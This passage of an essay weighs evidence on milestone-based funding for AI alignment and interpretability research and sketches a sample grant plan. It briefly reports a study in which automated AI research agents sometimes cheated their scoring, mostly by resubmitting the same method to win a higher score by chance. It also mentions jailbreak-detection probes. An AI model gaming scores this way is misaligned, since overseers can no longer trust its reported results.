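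Severance pay helped somewhat, even though it was only $2.50 in a session where people earned $24 on average. It raised the share of early choices outside the business district from 47% to 59%. The evidence that it led to more discoveries is weaker. Ederer and Manso's chart of final locations leaves out players whose games ended early, 13 of the 71 without severance pay and 21 of the 78 with it. If the percentages in the table leave them out too, counting them all as failures lowers the shares at the school to about 37% without severance pay and 47% with it. When they looked at every player's location after round 10, the effect of severance pay was not statistically significant.

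Huang, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planned to test all five schemes in Shanghai and the first three in Massachusetts. The trial was still running in March 2026. The Massachusetts part leaves out the threat of termination, so even a complete success there would not confirm the finding that matters most for milestones.

The structure of the problem also matters. *On Repeat* (2026) describes another lemonade experiment with two versions of the game. In the smooth version, small improvements lead steadily to the best answer, while in the rugged version they can leave a player stuck with a mediocre recipe. Ederer and Manso's game is closer to the rugged version. A threat of termination would presumably do less damage in the smooth version, because cautious and adventurous players reach the same answer.

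### Active management at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, uses milestones much more heavily than the NIH does. Its staff review each team's milestones and work plans every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* says that a manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing. Staff also change milestones, budgets and timelines during projects, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

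Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied how staff used these powers, drawing on the agency's internal records. They found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines. The changes depended more on poor performance than on good performance.

Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce research outputs in the short term than projects of the same final size that had not been cut. For example, a three-year project that the agency stopped after two years would be less likely to have produced outputs than a project planned for two years from the start.

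Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects. But if a team with a three-year plan was saving its main experiments for the last year, the cut itself caused some of the shortfall. Goldstein and Kearney's comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what the shortened projects would have done with their full budgets.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive when the funder is also willing to take large risks at the start. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), they report that ARPA-E staff took such risks by favouring creative proposals and ones that divided reviewers, without a significant loss in short-term performance. That study covers selection, not milestones, but the two may depend on each other, because a funder that can stop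 a project after six months risks less by backing one that half its reviewers dislike.

Neither study compares ARPA-E with an otherwise identical agency that didn't intervene in its projects. Goldstein told Physics Today that high-risk projects had not done worse than safer ones, citing a comparison of start-up companies. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the comparison left out start-ups that grew out of university research. Either way, ARPA-E differs from other programmes in whom it funds and how much it pays, so its record can't show the effect of its milestones alone.

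When an ARPA-E team misses a milestone, the programme director can decide that the target was wrong, move the date or change the plan. A researcher whose contract ties a payment to each deliverable has much less room to negotiate. The ARPA-E evidence is therefore mainly about what a knowledgeable manager can do with regular information, and hardly at all about whether conditional payments make people work better.

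Such managers are expensive. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports that ARPA-E had provided $2.6 billion by March 2021, and a typical award is a few million dollars. If an expert spent ten hours on each quarterly review at $100 an hour, twelve reviews over three years would cost $12,000, or 0.4% of a $3 million award. Two such reviews would cost $2,000, or 5% of a $40,000 stipend, not counting the researcher's own time.

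Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only research with a practical mission, on new technologies that could improve quickly, in fields where the existing system overlooks good ideas. Parts of AI safety fit that description, but the model also needs programme directors who can design a whole programme and choose its projects, and a fund with part-time managers would struggle to provide them.

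### Small grants before large ones

Another way to use a milestone is to make a small grant first and have recipients compete for a larger one. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme works like this. At the Department of Energy, a company could win about $150,000 for early testing (Phase 1) and apply about a year later for $1 million to develop the technology further (Phase 2). The department paid the grants as lump sums, took no shares and did not monitor the work.

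For *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell obtained the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants, including those it rejected. Her data covered competitions in renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels from 1995 to 2013, according to the department (2019). She compared companies just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, the method Laura Thomas-Walters proposed for AI safety fellowships.

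An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the research, reports a rise from 10% to 19%. Winners also patented more and were more likely to earn revenue, and the companies that were shortest of money benefited most. Howell thinks that the money itself mattered because it let companies build prototypes, and that investors were probably not just treating the award as a mark of quality. The National Academies later called her evidence striking.

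She found no similar effect of Phase 2 on venture capital, though it did produce some additional patents. Many Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Companies that had already found private investors had less reason to apply, so the second competition drew from a weaker group.

Howell's comparison is most useful as evidence about small, unmonitored lump sums, which clearly achieved something even though a company could have wasted the money without losing an instalment. It doesn't show that a large grant would have failed if the government had paid it at the start, because no company received both amounts at once. It also doesn't show whether companies worked harder in Phase 1 because they hoped for Phase 2.

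The missing Phase 2 applicants also suggest a drawback of second stages that the models don't include. The people who do best with a first grant have the best alternatives, so some will leave before the funder can offer them more, as can happen when a renewal is late. A fund that aims to help people's careers may count this as a success, but one that wanted more independent research loses some of its strongest researchers.

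Results from one programme may not apply even to similar ones. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises recent reviews of these small-business grants at five agencies. The reviewers found that the programmes worked, but in different ways at different agencies.

### Investors who live far away

In *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, Tian (2011) studied when venture capitalists stage their investments, using the distance between investor and company as a measure of how hard the company was to monitor. More distant investors used more rounds of funding, spaced them closer together and invested less in each.

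Staging appeared to help only companies far from their investors. Among those, companies funded in more stages were more likely to go public, performed better in the year they did, and were more likely to survive afterwards. Tian's findings suggest that investors use funding rounds as a substitute for visits. An investor who visits every month already knows whether the engineers have a working prototype and learns little from a formal review.

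If the same is true of grants, milestones would be most useful to funders who know least about the work. A regrantor who talks to a researcher every week would gain little from them, while a ministry that pays through a host organisation and never speaks to the researcher would gain more, as long as somebody at the ministry could understand the reports.

The evidence has serious limits, though. Investors choose how to stage each deal and may know things about the company that a study can't measure. They also own shares and often sit on the board, so they can replace the management or sell the business. A small charity has no such powers over an independent researcher, and its grants have no sensible equivalent of a company going public.

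### Where the findings conflict

Only some of these studies tested payment by milestone, and none tested it for someone living on a stipend.

| Study | Grant length | Tolerance of failure | Money that depends on interim results | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and Tham | Yes | No | No | Academics, with imaginary grants |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Partly | Yes, along with money and prestige | No | Established biomedical scientists |
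| Ederer and Manso | No | Yes | Yes, through the threat of termination | Volunteers in one-hour sessions |
| Goldstein and Kearney | Partly, when staff changed timelines | Partly | Yes, through cuts and extensions | Energy research teams |
| Howell | No | No | Partly, through a second competition | Small energy companies |
| Tian | Only the time between rounds | No | Partly, through the choice to reinvest | Start-up companies |

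Azoulay and colleagues found a large benefit from HHMI's support, while Myers and Tham found that longer grants barely changed what researchers said they would do. The most likely reason for the difference is that HHMI changed much more than the length of funding. A scientist with an HHMI appointment can abandon a failed project without losing the laboratory. A hypothetical five-year grant comes with no guarantee of support in the sixth year, so an academic without tenure still has to impress someone by then.

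The evidence on stopping projects is harder to reconcile. In the laboratory, the threat of termination made people play safe. ARPA-E can also end any team's project, yet it still funds very risky research. This may be because ARPA-E picks a risky project before the work begins, and a team funded to develop a new kind of battery can't meet its milestones by improving an old one. Players in the lemonade experiment could return to the safer business district at any time. They also faced a fixed target, whereas ARPA-E's staff can change a milestone that no longer makes sense.

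Ederer and Manso also ignored the money a funder saves by stopping, which was small in their game. Ending 13 of 71 games halfway saved about 9% of the rounds, but the share of all players who finished at the school seems to have dropped from about 80% to about 37%. The saving would matter much more where most projects fail, as they do in venture capital, and where the reviewer can tell which ones are failing.

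### How much applies to a six-month grant?

HHMI's scientists are the least like a newcomer with $35,000. They had laboratories, university posts and years of strong results before HHMI chose them. After a failed review, they could expect two years of support, as long as four six-month stipends. The evidence from HHMI is a good reason to give proven researchers long and forgiving support, and perhaps a few independent researchers have records strong enough to justify it. But the evidence doesn't show how a fund should treat someone it has never paid before.

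The companies Howell studied are somewhat closer to independent safety researchers. Phase 1 grants were small enough that monitoring would have been wasteful, and many of the companies had little other money. But a company can sell a prototype or shares, while a researcher generally can't sell a finding about a language model. A first stipend might still double a researcher's chances of finding another funder or an employer, and if a fund released its scores, others could test that using Howell's method.

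Ederer and Manso's lemonade stand game may resemble a small grant most closely, although it is the least realistic of the studies. It involved individuals, not institutions, and a short period with a decision halfway through. Players who faced termination had no wage to fall back on within the game. A researcher about to apply for a renewal is in much the same position as a player approaching round 10, so the results are evidence against strict renewals as well as strict milestones.

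The main difference between the players and researchers is that few players would have cared much about a game of selling lemonade. Some fixed-wage players did take it seriously. Of those who put in more effort, 65% ended at the school, compared with 47% of those who put in less, but with so few players the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a stipend works better for committed researchers than the overall figure of 60% suggests, but still not as well as a stipend followed by a reward for success.

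## Which alignment and interpretability projects suit milestones?

Milestones suit projects whose steps the researcher can predict and whose results someone else can check quickly. Building a benchmark usually meets both conditions, while mathematical theory usually meets neither. Judging progress may take ten minutes or a specialist's whole week, depending on the project. The checking times in this table are rough estimates.

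| Kind of work | How far ahead she can plan | Time to check | Milestone worth agreeing | What a negative result should mean for payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or benchmark | Most of the project | An hour or two | Someone else can run it | Full payment if it works, whatever it shows |
| Replication | Nearly all of it | A few hours | The agreed tests and comparisons | The same payment as for a positive result |
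| Exploratory interpretability | A few weeks | A day or more | A decision on what to do next | Living costs continue and the plan changes |
| Alignment theory | Hardly at all | Days or weeks | A written account and a conversation | No effect on the current grant |

### Tools and benchmarks

A milestone for a tool can be that a stranger can install it and get a sensible answer. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks made up of tasks that good methods should be able to solve. A reviewer could therefore test such a benchmark by running one method known to work and one known to be poor, and checking whether their scores differ.

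The number of items produced is an unreliable milestone. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about weapons and cyberattacks, at about $53 each. Paying the project by the question would have encouraged easy questions. An expert who read 50 of the first few hundred could have caught a problem before most of the money was spent. According to Manifund, the resulting test, WMDP, is now the standard way to check whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge.

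Tool builders change their plans too. Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 in 2023, when it was planned as a game. Its developers turned it into software for inspecting the internals of language models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Making a payment depend on finishing the game would have encouraged the developers to stick with a worse idea.

A disappointing finding doesn't justify withholding money from a researcher who has built what she promised. Joshua Clymer's benchmark, for example, produced a disappointing finding, but it was still what the LTFF had paid for. If a promised tool doesn't run, the funder can fairly withhold a final payment until it does.

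### Replications

A researcher repeating a published experiment can list nearly every run in advance, as the Manifund proposal to test an earlier finding on larger models did. The milestone should measure whether the researcher ran those tests properly. It makes sense to start by reproducing the original figure on the original model. If that fails, the fault may be in the researcher's code, and a failure on the larger model would reveal little about the finding.

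Replications mislead when the comparison is weak. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect concepts in text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels admit that promising results repeatedly fooled them. Each time they worked hard on a simpler method for comparison, the autoencoders' advantage disappeared. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, and if their pay had also depended on a positive result, they would have had a good reason to stop looking for a stronger method to compare against.

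The milestone should therefore name the competing method before the work begins. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering the model with an autoencoder scored 42.3, while a similar method that worked directly on the activations scored 84.5. The two methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap, but a funder who saw only the 42.3 would not have known that a simpler method scored about twice as high.

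Funders should pay the same amount whether or not the original finding holds up. They are paying to find out whether it does, and a careful negative result can save other people months of work.

### Exploratory interpretability

Milestones are a poor fit for exploratory projects, which start with a question and perhaps a few weeks of plausible experiments. In a progress report on Manifund, an independent researcher describes four months of work that began with models trained on sequences of actions and ended with sparse autoencoders, which had meanwhile become a significant advance in the field. Milestones written at the start could not have described this work very well. It produced two posts, one of them on changing how language models spell. The work went more slowly than the researcher had expected, and some of it may have duplicated other people's.

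A funder can sensibly ask researchers to decide whether a direction is worth continuing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends this for its own exploratory work in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025). Researchers set a period in advance, follow their curiosity, then try to show that what they found helps with a concrete task. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the end of the period, the researchers ideally talk to someone outside the project, and they may extend the period once.

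It is harder to check whether a finding is true. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers edited a model's activations and the answer changed as predicted. But the edit worked through a route the model didn't otherwise use, so it didn't show how the model normally reached its answer. In other experiments, standard interpretability scores were about the same for a trained model and a randomised one. Someone who has misunderstood the model can therefore meet a milestone such as "an edit that changes the model's behaviour" or "features with a high interpretability score".

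Cheap early steps also have a drawback. A researcher short of money would naturally start with a tiny model such as GPT-2 small, but the DeepMind team considers such models so far from current systems that a finding may be a quirk of the small model, so it holds projects that use them to a higher standard. A two-month check on a small model can show a funder that the code works and the effect exists, but it doesn't establish that the effect matters.

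When a researcher explores and finds nothing, the funder should still pay her for the time, and the two of them should agree on what to try next.

### Mathematical and conceptual theory

Theoretical projects give a funder very little to check midway. A researcher trying to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction may spend five months on a definition that turns out to be wrong. Her milestones could be writing down her definitions, proving a lemma or finding a counterexample. Software can check a fully formal proof, but not whether the definitions capture anything worth proving. If payment depends on proving a theorem by month three, she can choose an easy one.

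A funder should count a counterexample to a researcher's own conjecture as a real result. Progress is harder to judge when she has neither a proof nor a counterexample, because an outsider can't easily tell a hard problem from a lack of effort. An experienced grantmaker tried to assess Vanessa Kosoy's work before a grant and couldn't, and a progress report would have been no easier to understand. Talking to another mathematician every month or two would help a researcher in this position more than a deadline would, and would give the funder some evidence to consider when she asks for a renewal.

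Funders can also respond by backing less theory. In 2025, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. A commenter under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected to this general kind of planning, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should work this way, but thinks curiosity-driven research already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it. Both could be right, since a funder can support only a few theorists without directing their work.

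### When the field changes during the grant

Sparse autoencoders show how quickly a reasonable milestone can go out of date. After early results in 2023, to which LTFF grantees contributed, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals for the method: scaling it to larger models and doing more basic research on it. A common measure of progress was how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of components. This measure is ideal for a milestone in one respect, because anyone can compute it.

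The team later decided this had been a mistake. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* says that in the first six months the team learned little about whether autoencoders could do what it hoped. Many independent researchers' grants last only six months.

The team learned more when it tried to use the method for a practical task. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect users who were asking a language model for harmful help. They compared their standard method, a linear probe, with classifiers that could use only a few of an autoencoder's components. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which they trained on the model's activations using labelled examples. Some of the test requests came with jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, that were not in the classifiers' training data.

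They expected the autoencoder version to handle new jailbreaks better, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data. But with five or more components, it was almost perfect on familiar kinds of request and worse on new ones, while the linear probe was almost perfect on both. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when using autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer them. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it didn't call the method useless. It had used the autoencoders to discover that only its harmless examples contained questions, a flaw that could have let a classifier succeed by detecting question marks.

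Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe, so the experiment was weak evidence of how well autoencoders break activations into concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that this was only one of several failures behind the decision. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the method on different grounds. They say the bad results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as finding every text about dogs. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, for instance when trying to learn which features of a headline make people click.

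How well sparse autoencoders recover true features was still disputed in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that they recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. But recovery depends heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test in which one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 components at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. If a milestone had required 90% recovery, a researcher would have been paid with the first setting but not the second.

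Suppose a researcher began a six-month grant in January 2025 and promised an autoencoder with 10% less reconstruction error by June. She could have met that target even though a leading team in the field had stopped wanting such an autoencoder in March. But if her funder had cancelled the grant in response, it might have lost a good project on discovering unknown concepts. In March, the funder should have discussed with her whether she was trying to reduce reconstruction error or discover unknown concepts, and agreed to terms that let her act on the answer.

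### Steps that may soon take hours

Some milestones may also become outdated because AI agents can do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

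For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical safety research proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates how well a typical attempt did. Two of the three authors were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

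Each agent cost about $4 an hour. Running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors for training. That is less than a week of a $6,000-a-month stipend. A milestone such as "by month three, train a small model that flatters users less on four public benchmarks" may now take only a weekend of computing.

The study covers only faults that people already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. People also chose the benchmarks and checked that they worked. The agents' success is therefore not direct evidence that they could do a theorist's job or decide which pattern in a model is worth investigating. If the result holds up, the projects best suited to milestones will be those that least need six months of a person's time. A researcher planning one now should ask which steps an agent could do, and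 set aside her own time for choosing the tests and checking the answers.

The agents also sometimes cheated, as researchers might when they have a target to meet. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### One project under two plans

In a hypothetical six-month project, a researcher tests her suspicion that when a language model agrees with a user's mistake, its activations contain a sign that it had the right answer. She has $36,000 to live on and $6,000 for computing, and spends a total of $7,000 a month.

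| Time | Poor plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $21,000 | $1,500 for computing, plus $6,000 living costs at the start of every month |
| End of month two | Nothing due | Decision on whether the sign exists, then $4,500 for computing |
| End of month four | $10,500 if she has submitted a paper | A short call, with no money attached |
| End of month six | $10,500 if her detector is 90% accurate | Written account of everything she tried |

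Under the poor plan, she runs out of money after three months and works the fourth unpaid. Half of the grant also depends on things that may not happen. The better plan puts only $4,500 at risk, and she doesn't need that money for rent.

**The milestone is a decision instead of a paper.** A paper due in month four would push her to write up the first pattern that looked publishable. At month two she only needs to run a test that she and the funder agreed on at the start. She might write 400 questions, with the user insisting on a wrong answer in half of them. A simple classifier reading the model's activations would then have to identify the hidden right answer more often than someone reading only the model's reply, on subjects the classifier had not been trained on.

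If it does, she receives the $4,500 and tries a larger model. If it clearly doesn't, she and the funder choose another question, which the $4,500 can pay for instead. If the result is unclear, she gets two more weeks, but only once. DeepMind's two-week limit would be too short for the whole first stage, because she has to write the questions and build everything herself, but she could still talk to an outsider every two weeks.

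The funder saves hardly any money this way, but her last four months, which cost $24,000 in living expenses, can go to other work. She might otherwise spend them polishing a weak result.

**A fair comparison should replace the target score.** She could reach the 90% target with the same trick the agents tried, by repeating the test and reporting the best result. If her detector is really 85% accurate, it has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 90% on a test of 100 examples. If she draws ten fresh sets of examples and reports the best score, her chance of passing rises to about 65% without any improvement to the detector. A better plan fixes the number of tests beforehand and keeps some examples hidden from her until the end. It should also use more than one kind of example, since Chen and colleagues found that methods their agents tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise.

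**The researcher writes up what failed.** At the end she lists each attempt, why she made it and what happened, and shares the code. This gives the funder something for its money if the sign she is looking for turns out not to exist, and it may stop the next person from repeating her work. A reviewer can check the write-up by choosing one failed run and asking to see its records. The write-up should take about a week, because if it takes a month the funder is in effect asking for a paper again.

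A milestone-based grant can let the researcher change direction by agreement. She sends the funder a page explaining what she has learned, what she wants to do instead and how the remaining money would pay for it. She goes ahead if the funder doesn't object within a week. Both keep the original plan, so that nobody can later claim the new question was the aim all along. The researcher on Manifund who took up sparse autoencoders partway through a grant would have needed a clause like this under strict milestones.

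**Her stipend covers her living costs whatever she finds.** She can't control whether the sign is there, and protecting the stipend makes it easier for her to report a "no" at month two. The funder takes the risk that she will do little work for the last four months. It can refuse to renew her funding, and the agreement can let it stop paying if she abandons the work or fabricates results, but not if she turns out to be wrong.

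Few published plans are comparable to this one. The milestones that Alignment Project and Foresight grantees agree with their funders don't appear to be public. The closest match is a Manifund proposal led by Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, who asked for money for compute to build sparse autoencoders. He planned to compare settings, train a set for GPT-2 small, then move to models of about one billion and eight billion parameters as funding allowed, and publish a technical report on how to train them.

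McGrath's order is sensible because each stage costs more than the one before, and the early ones produce something useful even if the project stops there. In his summary, he gives no dates and doesn't say what result on the small model would make the larger ones a bad idea, though he links to a longer document. The invented plan needs that stopping criterion more, because its researcher doesn't yet know whether her effect exists, while McGrath was building tools for a method that people already wanted to use.

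### Checking the work and settling disputes

The reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to follow the test. For a tool, an experienced programmer is enough. For an interpretability project, the reviewer should have run similar experiments. For theory, only a few people may be qualified, so the researcher and funder should choose one together before the grant begins.

Even an expert reviewer's verdict may not be neutral. Marks and the DeepMind team are all experts, and they drew different lessons from the same experiment. A funder can avoid much of this trouble by asking the reviewer only whether the researcher ran the agreed test and what it showed, because two experts will usually give the same answer. Experts often disagree about whether an approach is still promising, so that question is better discussed when no payment depends on it.

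A mentor may be the best person for that conversation. One donor on Manifund, explaining a small grant for work on sparse autoencoders, cautioned that independent alignment research without mentoring "doesn't have a fantastic track record". A mentor who meets the researcher every fortnight will notice problems long before month two. But a mentor may also be too fond of the project to refuse a payment, so a second person should decide whether to release any money. Similarly, the AISI research sponsor who helps an applicant with a grant proposal does not sit on the panel that assesses it. While the applicant is still refining the proposal, AISI also sets how often the project will report, based on how much support the project needs from the sponsor.

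Funders should review milestone reports quickly. The Foresight Institute's eight-week target is reasonable for a new application, but a milestone review that long would take up nearly a third of a six-month grant. AISI's guidance for applicants sets no time limit for checking a milestone report. Open Philanthropy expected to answer 300-word expressions of interest within two weeks, and a reviewer who already knows the project could review a three-page report in the same time. If the funder misses the deadline, it should release the money automatically, so that the researcher doesn't go unpaid because of a delay that only the funder can prevent. Reviewing theoretical work may take a month, which does no harm as long as the stipend continues.

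AISI's guidance doesn't explain how to contest a decision. For a small grant, the agreement can set out a procedure in one paragraph. The reviewer gives written reasons for a refusal, and the researcher has a week to reply or supply what is missing. If they still disagree, a second reviewer, agreed on at the start, checks only whether the researcher ran the agreed test. With $4,500 at stake, it would be wasteful to spend more than three or four hours of an expert's time on the dispute, or about $400 at $100 an hour. If the second reviewer can't tell either, the funder should pay the researcher, because it had the chance to write a clearer milestone.
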